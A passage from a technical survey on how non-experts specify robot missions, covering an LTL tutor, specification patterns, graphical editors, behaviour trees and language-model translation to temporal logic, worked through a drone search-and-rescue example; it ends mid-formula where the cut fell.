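The catalogue is the basis of the LTL Tutor, a free website that sets exercises and explains mistakes. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues describe it in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025). They intend it for people who know some basic logic and have perhaps heard a lecture or two on LTL, so it supplements a course.

Each exercise starts from a random formula with at most four propositions. The tutor then rewrites the formula according to rules, and each rule corresponds to a known misconception. If the right answer is G(p → F r), the rules produce these wrong ones:

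- p → F r, for a learner who thinks "always" goes without saying
- G(p → r), for a learner who leaves out "eventually"
- F(p → F r), for a learner who mixes up "always" and "eventually"

A learner who picks one of these has probably made the corresponding mistake. Random changes would be less informative because few people would choose G(p ∧ F r), and it would be hard to tell why those people chose it. In other exercises, the learner decides whether a trace satisfies a formula or picks the one trace that does.

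After a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace on which the learner's formula and the right one differ. It also adds to a running score for the misconception behind the answer, with recent mistakes counting more than old ones. It uses these scores to estimate the learner's most likely misconceptions, and includes the related operators more often in the next set of exercises. Someone who keeps forgetting "always" will see more formulas with G. After five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the learner's most likely misconception in general terms, since one mistake could be a slip.

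The rules don't cover every misconception equally well. For people who think that x U y doesn't require y to happen, the published rule turns x U y into (x U y) ∧ F y. The two formulas are equivalent because x U y already requires y to happen, so a learner who picks the longer one is correct. The extra F y does suggest a misunderstanding, as Greenman and colleagues had pointed out, but marking the answer wrong would be unfair. The tutor therefore needs another way to detect this misreading, which affected half of the 2021 class.

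By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions in the tutor and got 23% of them wrong. The most common misconception, a missing "always", accounted for 29% of the mistakes. The average user answered about nine questions and made about two mistakes, fewer than the five that trigger the general explanation. Prasad and colleagues do not compare learners who had the tutor with learners who did not, so these figures do not show whether it helps. In the 2026 talk, they examined whether learners improve, using a statistical model that estimates the chance of a right answer from the learner, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions answered so far. Such a model can detect improvement with practice, but most learners were presumably taking a course at the same time, and separating the effect of practice from that of the course would require a comparison group.

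The tutor can also diagnose only the mistakes in its catalogue. In the 2024 data, 96 of the 504 wrong answers in the three main tasks fitted none of the categories, some because they combined several mistakes.

A newer approach searches for patterns in mistakes automatically. Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, gave a language model pairs of wrong and right formulas from students' exercises. The model proposed rules for turning the wrong formulas into the right ones, and an ordinary program checked how many pairs each rule explained. For propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, the rules explained 84% of 6,106 pairs. For CTL, a temporal logic that describes a system's possible futures instead of a single trace, they explained only 36% of 7,210 pairs. Mistakes in temporal logic may be more varied.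 A rule also counts only if it repairs the whole formula by itself, so an answer with two separate mistakes can easily go unexplained.

Students often reverse "only if", a mistake that Killich and colleagues use as an example. It has nothing to do with time, but it could easily turn up in a mission. Suppose the drone may be at cabin C only if it has a radio signal (s). The right formula is G(c → s). The reversed version, G(s → c), requires the drone to be at cabin C whenever it has a signal, so a flight that starts at cabin A with a signal violates it immediately.

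### People without training

Everyone in the Greenman studies was a student or a researcher. Even the newcomers were university students on a technical course who had read a textbook chapter beforehand. Farmers and rescue volunteers would probably make at least as many mistakes, but the studies did not include them. In the 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues describe a study of people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, but the participants only classified traces and did not write formulas.

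The closest evidence on writing specifications comes from home automation, where people without programming experience set up rules such as "if it begins to rain, then close the window". These trigger-action rules contain no logical symbols, but people still get them wrong. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap* (2019), point out that the rain rule doesn't guarantee a closed window. It acts only when the rain starts, so if someone opens the window ten minutes later, it stays open. The user wanted the window to be closed whenever it is raining, which is written G(raining → closed). Similarly, if the volunteer's order to stay out of the burn area is written as "if you enter the burn area, turn back", it takes effect only once the drone is already inside.

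The rain rule fails because it treats a state, which lasts, as an event, which happens at one moment. Two user studies by Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* (2015), found that people interpreted trigger-action rules inconsistently when the rules mixed events and states. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro described this confusion as frequent among non-programmers and looked for wording that would prevent it. The logic students who took "Blue will turn on" to mean a change from off to on faced the same ambiguity. In the cabin mission, "if you see a person" could mean the moment when someone comes into view or the whole time they are visible. The first reading requires one report per sighting, and the second requires the drone to keep reporting for as long as the person is visible.

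Zhang and colleagues thought that people might do better if they could state what should always or never be true and let software work out the rules. They first asked 71 owners of smart devices, only 24% of whom had a degree or job in computing, to write ten such statements each. Nearly all the statements fitted one of seven simple forms, such as "the stove should always be off if no one is home". The instructions asked for things that should always or never be true, so this result doesn't show that people rarely want anything more complicated. Seeing examples also affected what people wrote. About a third of the statements from people who saw no examples had a condition attached, compared with more than 60% from those who saw four.

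The researchers then built menus, one for each form, that produce the LTL formula automatically, and a program that turns the formula into rules. For the window, the program produces two rules: close it if rain starts while it is open, and close it if someone opens it while it is raining. In a second study, they randomly assigned 78 people to write either ordinary trigger-action rules or always-and-never statements. Each person tried to express seven of fourteen behaviours. For each behaviour, a larger share of people succeeded with the statements than with the rules.

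The researchers supplied the behaviours, so users didn't have to work out what they wanted, and a smart home rarely needs anything as complex as a search in a fixed order. Still, the menus prevent the most common mistake in the LTL surveys, forgetting the G operator, because the software adds it when a user picks "should always" from a list.

Repairing a faulty rule is a separate task from writing one. In 2022 a team that included Littman, Ur and Lu carried out the first study of how users debug trigger-action rules from start to finish, in a simulated smart home. Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours on it. The students and researchers in the LTL surveys did no such debugging, because they wrote each formula once and did not see what a system would do with it.

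## Templates, structured English and graphical editors

The smart-home menus in the AutoTap study helped people because the software added the "always" for them. Tools for robots extend this idea to larger missions. Some offer ready-made formulas with gaps to fill in, and some accept restricted English. Others let the operator stack blocks, draw on a map or connect boxes with arrows. Nearly all of them prevent mistakes in notation, but they differ in which missions they can express, and few have been tested with their intended users.

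### Twenty-two patterns for robot missions

A specification pattern pairs a common kind of requirement with a ready-made formula, so the user only supplies the places, events and actions. Software engineers have had catalogues of these patterns for ordinary programs since the 1990s. To build one for mobile robots, Menghi and colleagues went through 306 papers published in four leading robotics venues between 2013 and 2017 and extracted 245 mission requirements. Two of the researchers labelled each requirement with keywords. For example, they labelled a requirement to patrol a site and read the dials at four checkpoints with "patrol" and "instantaneous reaction". They then merged keywords that described the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", and dropped those that only named an action, such as "balance".

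The resulting catalogue, including a few patterns they added later, has 22 entries:

- Ten movement patterns. Five are for visiting a set of places and five for patrolling them forever. Each five runs from "in any order" to "in strict order", plus a "fair" version that is meant to visit all places about equally often.
- Six avoidance patterns: never go there, not before some condition holds, not after some event, and at most, at least or exactly a given number of times.
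- Six trigger patterns, such as reacting in the same step, in the next step or eventually, and waiting in one place until something happens.

A catalogue can help its users avoid mistakes in writing formulas. Both students and researchers in the LTL surveys got the "exactly once" requirement wrong, but the template for the "exactly" pattern gives the correct formula. For a single visit to cabin A, it is ¬a U (a ∧ X G ¬a).

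Each entry also describes variations and related patterns. Take Strict Ordered Patrolling, and suppose the volunteer wants a drone to watch cabins A and B all night, alternating between them. The template for two places is

G F(a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ G(b → X(¬b U a)) ∧ G(a → X(¬a U b))

The first clause makes the drone keep visiting A and then B. The second makes it start with A. The last two require it to visit the other cabin before returning to the one it just visited.

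A drone that hovers at cabin A for two steps violates this formula, because the last clause doesn't allow it to be at A in the next step. For this case, the catalogue gives a variation in which the last two clauses apply only when the drone leaves:

G((b ∧ X ¬b) → X(¬b U a)) ∧ G((a ∧ X ¬a) → X(¬a U b))

A user therefore has to know whether the robot's steps are visits or ticks of a clock. The patrol patterns are also written for traces that never end. In LTLf, the first clause would require the drone to be at both cabins at its last step, so no real flight could satisfy it.

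### Assembling the cabin mission

The formula M from the first section consists entirely of patterns from the catalogue:

| Part of the instruction | Pattern | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Check A and come back | Sequenced Visit: A, home | F(a ∧ F h) |
| Check B and come back | Sequenced Visit: B, home | F(b ∧ F h) |
| Check C and come back | Sequenced Visit: C, home | F(c ∧ F h) |
| Stay out of the burn area | Global Avoidance: burn area | G ¬n |
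| If you see a person, report it | Delayed Reaction: sighting, report | G(p → F r) |

Joining the five rows with "and" gives M, without the volunteer having to write any temporal operators. Some of the other readings are just as easy to specify. The volunteer can replace Delayed Reaction with Prompt Reaction to require a report at the very next step, or add Ordered Visit to require a fixed order of cabins.

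But the volunteer still has to pick the right patterns. The obvious choice for "check cabins A, B and C and come back" is a plain Visit with four places, which gives F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F h. This is the beginner's formula from the first section, which a drone can satisfy without coming back. If anything, the catalogue makes this mistake easier, because the name "Visit" sounds right.

A volunteer who wants the drone to come home after each cabin may also go wrong by entering "A, home, B, home, C, home" as an Ordered Visit. Under this template, the drone may not visit a place until it has visited the one before it in the list. Home comes both before and after B, so the drone may not visit B before home or home before B, and no flight is possible. The pattern is meant for lists in which every place appears once. The volunteer needs G(a → ((¬b ∧ ¬c) U h)) and the corresponding formulas for B and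 C, but no pattern in the catalogue has that form.

### How well the patterns fit

Menghi and colleagues tested the catalogue on 436 requirements in plain English, nearly all from 11 robot applications built with a development tool called Spectra. Two of them went through the list independently:

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| At least one of them could not express it with the patterns | 66 |
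| At least one of them found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Both found it clear and chose the same patterns | 112 |
| Both found it clear but chose different patterns | 156 |

The catalogue could express 370 of the 436, or 85%. The last two rows are more worrying for a non-expert. The two people agreed on the patterns for only 42% of the 268 requirements they both considered clear, although both had helped design the catalogue. Some of their differing choices may specify the same behaviour, but a rescue volunteer is unlikely to choose more consistently than they did.

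Most users would need to learn only a few patterns. Six of them (Instantaneous Reaction, Delayed Reaction, Visit and three kinds of avoidance) account for 335 of the 342 uses that Menghi and colleagues counted. Spectra accepts only part of LTL, and this restriction favours short rules about reactions, so patrol drones would probably need more of the movement patterns.

Menghi and colleagues also report that the patterns cover 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications, or 92%. This figure is less impressive than it looks. All but 35 of the specifications came from Spectra, and a script found the original patterns in 424 of those 1,216. The total also includes 127 statements about how the robot starts, which contain no temporal operator, and 129 formulas that matched only after rewriting. Another 442 match patterns that the team added after seeing those formulas, so these matches are to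 be expected.

To check the templates, Menghi and colleagues rewrote each one in a different notation and used software to confirm that the two versions were equivalent. They then combined patterns into ten missions and tried each on 12 random maps. A model checker found a plan in 25 of the 120 cases. They watched the simulated robot carry out these plans and found no errors.

At least one template doesn't do what its description says, however. Fair Visit should keep the numbers of visits to each place within one of each other. For three cabins, the printed formula is

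F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ G(a → X(¬a W b)) ∧ G(b → X(¬b W c)) ∧ G(c → X(¬c W a))

where W is the weak "until" that allows the right-hand side never to happen. The flight a, b, a, c, b, a satisfies every clause, although it visits A three times and C once. The flight a, c, a, b is fair by the description, with two visits to A and one to each of the others, but it violates the formula because the drone returns to A before going to B. The formula even rejects one of the traces that Menghi and colleagues print as an example of a fair visit. Comparing two formal versions can't catch a mistake like this if both contain it. Users of a catalogue rely on someone having tried its templates on traces, and it takes only a few minutes to do so for the ones a mission needs.

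### Restricted English

*PsALM*, by Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, describes an editor in which users write missions in structured English by joining patterns with AND and OR. The program identifies the patterns, fills in their templates and produces a formula in LTL or CTL, which can then be passed to a planner, a model checker or a simulator. The team used PsALM for five missions developed with Bosch and PAL Robotics, and real robots carried out the plans. One mission, in which a robot makes coffee and delivers it to employees, uses the Strict Ordered Visit and Instantaneous Reaction patterns.

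LTLMoP, a 2010 toolkit for robot controllers, and NASA's requirements tool FRET also translate restricted English into formulas. In this approach, the grammar allows a fixed set of sentence forms, each with slots and its own formula, and the software rejects anything else. Every accepted sentence therefore translates into exactly one formula, but the writer may have meant something else.

Suppose a tool offers the form "avoid [place] until [condition]", backed by the catalogue's Past Avoidance pattern. The volunteer writes:

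- Sentence: avoid cabin C until the warden gives the all-clear.
- Formula: ¬c U g, where g means that the warden gives the all-clear.

The template uses the strong "until", so the formula also requires the all-clear to come. A planner can't make the warden give it, so it will report that the mission is impossible. This will baffle an operator who only told the drone to keep away from a cabin. Half of one class in the LTL surveys misread "until" in the same way, and here the structured English hides the mistake. The case isn't rare, since Past Avoidance was the second most common pattern in the 436 requirements.

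PsALM users can fix this with OR. "Past Avoidance or Global Avoidance" gives (¬c U g) ∨ G ¬c, the weak "until" that the volunteer meant. But users wouldn't think to add Global Avoidance without knowing what is wrong with Past Avoidance alone.

Plain-English examples can also mislead users. Menghi and colleagues illustrate Past Avoidance with the rule that if the robot enters location 1, it should not have visited location 2 before. A user who fills in the template ¬(…) U (…) in the order of that sentence gets ¬l₁ U l₂, which instead requires the robot to visit location 2 before location 1.

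### Thirty editors for end users

Most robots that people can buy come with a programming environment rather than a pattern catalogue. *A survey on the design space of end-user-oriented languages* (Dragule, Berger and colleagues, 2021) examined 30 environments in which users with little programming experience can give missions to mobile robots. The researchers searched the web, research papers and the websites of 59 commercial robots, and included only environments that had a visual language and that people could buy or download. They describe how the environments differ using 137 features, although Dragule's later thesis, *Programming Robots for Activities of Everyday Life*, gives the number as 133.

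In 23 of the 30 graphical editors, the user snaps coloured blocks together, as in Scratch. Four use diagrams of boxes and arrows, and three use flowcharts. Most of the editors are used mainly for teaching. The blocks prevent many syntax errors because they only fit where they belong. In one example, a toy robot follows a line using a loop and a single condition that steers it one way if its sensor detects white and the other way if not. The same program in C takes 20 lines, most of which have nothing to do with the task.

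These languages are easy to start with, but they describe a mission at a low level. In 29 of the 30 environments, the user writes out commands and the robot carries out exactly those. The volunteer could stack "fly to A", "fly to B", "fly to C" and "fly home" in a minute. "Stay out of the burn area" does not fit naturally into that stack, because it is a condition on the whole flight. The volunteer would have to find a route around the area and add its stops by hand. Dragule and colleagues conclude that this way of working is error-prone and that languages for stating goals look more promising.

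The environments also offer little help in finding errors. Ten have a simulator and nine have a debugger, but a simulator shows only one flight at a time, and the user has to spot any errors. Formal checking is not among the main features the survey compares, and it would be hard to add to most of the environments. A block program specifies what the robot does but not what it must achieve, so a model checker would have no requirements to check it against.

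The FLYAQ environment suits the cabin mission much better. Its users draw on a map to mark where drones should go, what they should photograph and which zones they must not enter, and the software works out the detailed flight commands. In one example, a drone follows a street, takes photos at set distances and keeps out of two no-fly zones. Drawing also grounds part of the mission, since the outline on the map defines the burn area. But a map offers no obvious way to show order, deadlines or what to do when someone appears. Some research editors turn drawings into temporal logic, including the graphical language for LTL missions that Srinivas and colleagues presented in 2013, and ViSpec, which produces formulas with time limits and measured quantities.

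### Behaviour trees and state machines

Two other kinds of diagram can express reactions, and robotics engineers use both widely. A state machine has one box for each thing the robot may be doing, and arrows labelled with the events that make it switch. A behaviour tree, which comes from video games, arranges actions and conditions under branching nodes. Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, found that behaviour trees are spreading rapidly in open-source robotics projects. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, compared both with two less common notations by modelling realistic missions in all four, and asked experts to check their conclusions.

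The root of a behaviour tree sends out signals, called ticks, many times during a mission. Each node that receives a tick returns Success, Failure or Running. A "sequence" node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A "fallback" node uses the same order but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running.

Suppose the volunteer puts five children under one sequence:

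1. A fallback with the condition "nobody in view" and the action "report"
2. Fly to A
3. Fly to B
4. Fly to C
5. Fly home

The diagram looks right but produces one of two faults, depending on whether the sequence remembers which children have finished. If it doesn't, the drone reaches A and sets off for B, but at the next tick the sequence starts again from the left and, because the drone is no longer at A, sends it back. If the sequence does remember, the drone completes its round but checks for people only at take-off, when nobody is in view. According to Filippone and colleagues, one of the two most popular libraries for behaviour trees uses nodes with memory by default and the other does not, so which fault the same diagram produces can depend on the library.

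The solution is to put the four flights in a sequence with memory, and to put that sequence and the fallback under another sequence, which has no memory. The drone then looks for people at every tick and still keeps its place in the round. But it also reports repeatedly while someone remains in view, and if the radio fails, "report" returns Failure and the flights stop. Filippone and colleagues consider this overloaded "Failure" one of the main weaknesses of behaviour trees, because a broken action and an unmet condition both return it. They also judge the trees less immediately clear to non-experts, who have to simulate the ticks in their heads to see what the robot will do.

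A state machine shows the order with arrows the reader can follow, but interruptions complicate it. The drone may see a person on any of the four flights, so each flight needs an arrow to "report" and another back. Grouping the flights in one large box saves arrows, but the machine then needs a special state that records which flight to resume. Every further event, such as a low battery, adds more arrows or states. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), which tested both notations in simulation and on a real robot, found that they produced the same behaviour, but that behaviour trees became easier to maintain as the task grew more complex.

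A non-expert who sets up one modest mission may care more about reading the diagram than maintaining it. Swaib, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with end users, reported in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*. On a five-point scale, participants rated both behavior trees and state machines above the midpoint for comprehension, with a negligible difference, and rated state machines slightly higher for usability. Each notation had its own editor, Groot for the trees and FlexBE for the state machines, so the usability difference may have more to do with the editors than the notations. Swaib and colleagues also conclude that end users need basic training in both notations, and in programming and robotics, which is a large demand on a volunteer.

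Neither diagram handles time well. If a hospital robot should try again in five minutes because a patient is out, somebody has to program the wait as a custom action. Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which companies use to draw office workflows, has ready-made symbols for timers, messages and tasks that people carry out. In the comparison by Filippone and colleagues, it has the richest vocabulary of the four notations, but its diagrams get crowded when they describe a robot's behaviour in detail. The remaining notation, hierarchical task networks, lets a planner break large tasks into smaller ones but cannot express reactions to events. Filippone and colleagues recommend combining notations, for example BPMN for the whole mission and behaviour trees for individual tasks.

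### Starting from an old mission

MissionLab, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, originally required users to draw state machines. Its developers then looked for ways to make this drawing unnecessary, and tested each step with people. *Usability Evaluation of an Automated Mission Repair Mechanism for Mobile Robot Mission* (Moshkina, Endo and Arkin, 2006) describes the result, a wizard that reuses old missions. The user marks the task on a map and answers questions such as whether it takes place indoors. The wizard retrieves saved missions that fit, adjusts the number of robots and the coordinates, and rates each mission with up to five stars. A mission loses stars if it doesn't quite match or if an earlier user reported that it failed.

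In an earlier study, users planned missions faster with the wizard than by drawing the state machine by hand, and their plans for complex missions were more accurate. This is some of the best evidence that hiding the notation helps. The wizard depends on someone having saved a suitable mission, though, and a first search after a wildfire may not resemble anything in the library.

Moshkina and colleagues then added help with repairing missions that had gone wrong. The user replays a recording of the run, much like a video, and stops it at the point of failure. The software looks up which state the robot was in, asks a few set questions and applies one of three repairs:

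- It moves a waypoint that was in the wrong place.
- It inserts an action that was missing.
- It replaces a wrong action with the right one.

Moshkina and colleagues tested the repair aid with 30 people, half of whom had the aid. Each person received one mission for each kind of fault. In one, enemy robots appeared on the planned route. In another, a survey of a contaminated building lacked a step, and in the third, a robot sent to monitor hostages had the wrong task. The researchers measured working time, excluding the time the computer spent compiling and simulating, and scored each mission against three or seven criteria, such as whether the robot found the biohazard. Participants also rated ease of use and satisfaction. So many missions met all their criteria that the researchers decided to compare the share of complete successes as well.

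About two-thirds of the participants had no technical background, and none worked in a robotics laboratory, so they resembled real operators more closely than the students in the LTL surveys did. But they received more training than most operators would. Each worked through four tutorials before the tests, in a session of up to five hours.

The repair method looks for the cause of a failure at the point where the user stops the recording. This is a weakness, though the three faults don't show it, because a failure often becomes visible long after its cause. If the drone lands without having reported a person at cabin B, the volunteer may well stop the recording at the landing, where inserting a report would be too late to help anyone. The method also leaves the user to decide whether a run has failed, as Moshkina and colleagues acknowledge, because different users may want different things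 from the same mission.

### Choosing between them

| Tool | What the operator does | What it leaves out | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in PsALM | Picks patterns, fills in places and events, joins them with AND and OR | Time limits, patterns inside other patterns | Left to future work by Menghi and colleagues |
| Block editors | Stacks commands in order | Rules for the whole mission, such as "never enter" | Not covered in the survey by Dragule and colleagues |
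| Behaviour trees and state machines | Connects actions, conditions and events | Waiting and deadlines, without custom code | Both rated above the midpoint for comprehension |
| MissionLab's wizard | Describes the task and adapts a saved mission | Tasks unlike any in the library | Faster than drawing by hand, and more accurate for complex missions |

The choice of tool depends largely on whether the mission includes something that must never happen. A block program and a few trial runs are probably enough for a toy robot or a museum guide. If the drone must not enter the fire, the operator needs a tool that produces a formula, because a planner needs one to apply the rule on every route and a model checker needs one to confirm it. Patterns are the better choice here, ideally with a map for marking the zones.

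However, the pattern catalogue was written for robotics engineers, and nobody has shown that volunteers can use it. The nearest evidence is the AutoTap study, whose participants did well with always-and-never templates but had only seven to choose from. Since six patterns account for nearly all the uses in the Spectra requirements, a tool for rescue volunteers could offer only those six and leave the other sixteen for specialists. For each template, it could show one flight that the template allows and one that it forbids.

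Some missions still won't fit any fixed set of templates. The volunteer who wants the drone to return home after each cabin needs one pattern nested inside another, which PsALM doesn't support. The catalogue also has no pattern for a thirty-second limit on reports. PsALM lets users edit the generated formula in such cases, but they then have to write temporal logic themselves.

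## Translating plain language with a language model

Templates only cover the missions their designers thought of. A language model accepts any sentence and drafts a formula for it, so the volunteer could type the cabin instruction in their own words. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) divides these translators into three generations. The first accepted only structured English, the second learned from pairs of sentences and formulas, and most translators now rely on large language models. Four systems from 2023 still serve as baselines. NL2LTL and nl2spec prompt a large model for the formula. NL2TL uses a large model to pick out names and a small trained model to write the formula. Lang2LTL also matches the names to a map.

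### From a sentence to a formula

Many translators split the work into steps. For the cabin mission they could go like this:

1. Lifting replaces each phrase about a place, object or event with a placeholder: "Check P1, P2 and P3 and P4. Stay out of P5. If P6, P7."
2. Translation turns the structure of the sentence into a formula: F(P1 ∧ F P4) ∧ F(P2 ∧ F P4) ∧ F(P3 ∧ F P4) ∧ G ¬P5 ∧ G(P6 → F P7).
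3. Grounding puts the system's own names in: P1 becomes at(cabin_A), P5 becomes in(burn_area), and so on.
4. Checking looks for signs that the formula is wrong.

Lifting helps because commands about different things often share the same structure. In "Check P1 and come back", P1 can stand for a cabin, a shelf or a valve, so the translator needs fewer training examples.

Replacing phrases with placeholders is harder than it looks. "Come back" names no place, so the software has to infer that P4 means home. In "stay out of the burn area", the placeholder should cover only "the burn area". If it covers the whole phrase, P5 means that the drone is staying out, and G ¬P5 requires the drone to stay in the burn area. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) deliberately include this problem in their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, where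 the search-and-rescue robot has an action called "avoid". Large models can also alter the rest of the sentence. In an example from *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inserted the placeholders but dropped the word "eventually" while copying the sentence.

In this research, "grounding" usually means choosing the right name from the system's list. Someone still has to connect the names to the world, which Schön and colleagues describe as a labelling function that takes the robot's current state and returns the propositions that are true in it. For the drone, it might return at(cabin_A) whenever the GPS position is within ten metres of the cabin. An engineer writes this function in advance, and if it has the wrong coordinates, the drone will go to the wrong place even if the translation is perfect.

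A program can automatically check that the formula is grammatical, that at least one trace satisfies it and that at least one doesn't. If the program has example traces, it can also test the formula on those. These checks don't compare the formula with what the volunteer wanted.

### Where the errors come in

VLTL-Bench tests each step separately. English and colleagues took 43 sentence patterns with their formulas, 36 of them from the nl2spec work, and filled them with places, objects and actions from three settings: a search-and-rescue site, a street with traffic lights and a warehouse. Each entry includes the correct answer for every step, along with one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The table gives the best score for each step.

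| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (GPT-4.1-mini) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation (NL2TL's trained model) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every name in the sentence (best of three GPT models) | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Product of the three | 64.8% | 49.7% | 12.1% |
| Best reported end-to-end score | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The product is only an illustration. It assumes that the steps fail independently, so a sentence that is hard to lift is no harder to ground than any other. It also treats the lifting score as a success rate, although the score measures how well the marked words overlap with the right ones. Still, it shows that nearly all the losses come from the names rather than the structure of the sentence.

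The reported end-to-end scores don't match the products because they come from a different test. They are almost identical to the scores for accepting the good trace and rejecting the bad one, and a wrong formula can easily do both. Suppose the good trace for the cabin mission is a, b, c, h and the bad one is a, b, h, c. The formula F(c ∧ F h) separates them, although it leaves out cabins A and B, the fire and the report. This probably explains how 46% of the warehouse formulas passed when at most 13% of the groundings were completely right. For search and rescue, the reported score is below the product, perhaps because that run didn't use the best grounding model.

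A formula with more names is also more likely to contain an error. In the search-and-rescue setting, GPT-4o-mini matched 82.3% of individual names correctly. If each of the seven propositions in formula M independently had that chance of being matched correctly, all seven would be right in about 26% of attempts (0.823⁷).

The warehouse is hardest because its sentences use roundabout descriptions. A bench appears as "the long chair" and a wine glass as "the glass for alcoholic beverage". These phrases are unrealistic for a warehouse, but local people do use names that differ from the map's, such as "the Miller place" for cabin B. The grounding test used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may well do better.

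### Choosing from the system's own names

A more direct remedy is to make the software choose from a list. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) starts from the system's signature, which lists the available statements, such as deliver(item, location), and the available items and locations. It chooses the statement first. The statement determines what kinds of things can fill its slots, so GinSign then chooses the item and the location from separate lists. With 50 items and 30 locations, choosing both at once would involve 1,500 options, while choosing them separately involves 50 and 30. Choosing the statement first also prevents errors such as putting a loading dock in the item slot.

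A small language model, BERT, makes each choice. It takes the phrase from the instruction and the candidate names as input and selects one of the names. If the list is too long, it selects one name from each part of the list and then chooses among those. Because the names are part of the input, an engineer can swap in another robot's list without retraining the model.

On VLTL-Bench, GinSign's formulas were equivalent to the reference in 98.3% of cases for traffic lights, 93.4% for search and rescue and 95.0% for the warehouse. Lang2LTL got the structure right every time, but only 73.6%, 59.0% and 38.8% of its complete formulas were correct in the same three domains. The end-to-end scores that GinSign reports for NL2TL match those in VLTL-Bench and appear to come from the lenient two-trace test, so the real gap between GinSign and NL2TL may be larger than the reported one.

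GinSign's results against GPT-4o were more mixed. For the items and locations, GinSign had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and wrong names) of 94.2% in the warehouse, against 70.3% for GPT-4o. In search and rescue, GPT-4o scored higher, with 95.1% against GinSign's 91.1%.

GinSign performs worse on names it did not see in training. When English and colleagues held back some warehouse names, its F1 score for items and locations fell to 66.7%, though it stayed above 96% in the other two settings. When they held back a whole setting, its score in that setting was between 61% and 68%. A rescue team with its own list of places should expect more mistakes than in the headline results, unless someone trains the model on that list. GinSign also assumes the list stays fixed, and it doesn't handle numbers or time limits.

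Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, deal with the numbers. In their system, a language model works out the structure of an STL formula and leaves the arithmetic to four small programs, which convert durations, convert units, evaluate expressions and compute differences between times. "Within half an hour, climb above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more" becomes

F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

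in seconds, metres and metres per second. If the volunteer asks the drone to stay 150 feet from the fire, the threshold is 45.72 m, and a model that does the sum in its head may get it slightly wrong without anyone noticing.

Ye and colleagues also built a benchmark of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements, 73% of which need some calculation. They treat "rises above" with care because it can mean either an event or a state, a distinction that also confuses users of home automation. They report that their model, with only 4 billion parameters, outperformed the other systems they tested. The model runs locally, so a company does not have to send its requirements to an outside service.

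### Restricting the output to valid grammar

The GraFT system restricts a language model to writing formulas. A language model writes one token (a symbol or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The T5 model that GraFT uses has about 32,000 tokens. GraFT tracks which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which leaves between 1 and 20 options.

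Suppose the formula so far is G, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to the word "never" as the next token, 30% to ¬ and 10% to an opening bracket. GraFT removes "never" because it is not a symbol of the logic, and the probability of ¬ rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

GraFT applies the same restriction in training. Training usually minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the right token. If ¬ is the right token here, this loss is 1.20 without the restriction and 0.29 with it. Removing invalid tokens can only raise the probability of the right one, so the loss never gets larger. More usefully, the model no longer has to learn that "never" isn't a symbol. English and colleagues argue that it should therefore learn faster, especially from few examples.

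They restrict the lifting step as well. A BERT model gives each word a number, which is 0 if the word belongs to no proposition and otherwise 1 to 5, depending on the proposition. The model doesn't rewrite the sentence, so it can't drop an "eventually". It can also give different words the same number. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", "asset" and "it" share one number, and "24th avenue" and "there" share another.

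English and colleagues tested the complete system on 1,000 examples from each of three older collections of robot commands:

| System | Training examples | Cleanup World | GLTL | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL with GPT-4o-mini | none | 69.9% | 74.4% | 65.3% |
| nl2spec with GPT-4o-mini | none | 78.6% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| NL2TL with GPT-4 and T5 | 500 | 91.5% | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| GraFT | 500 | 97.7% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
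| NL2TL with GPT-4 and T5 | 2,000 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| GraFT | 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

These collections contain few distinct formulas. Cleanup World has 2,130 sentences but only 39 formulas, so nearly every answer probably appeared in a trained model's training data. When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two collections and tested it on the third, it scored 63.2% on Cleanup World, 41.1% on GLTL and 21.2% on Navigation. NL2TL scored 60.2%, 23.1% and 14.6%. The paper reports an average gain of 14 points outside the training data, but that average includes results on the collections used for training. The average gain on the collections left out is about 9 points.

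The restriction also doesn't ensure that a formula has the intended meaning. Both G ¬n and ¬G n are grammatical, but only the first requires the drone to stay out of the fire.

### Training against a verifier

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) reward a model for formulas that pass logical checks. The model writes stilted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually r", which an ordinary program converts to the LTL formula G(p → F r). Another program then checks the result, and a repair module tries to fix outputs that fail.

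After ordinary training on examples, the model goes through a round of reinforcement learning with the reward

R = α · [it parses] + β · [it is satisfiable and not trivial] − γ · (number of repairs)

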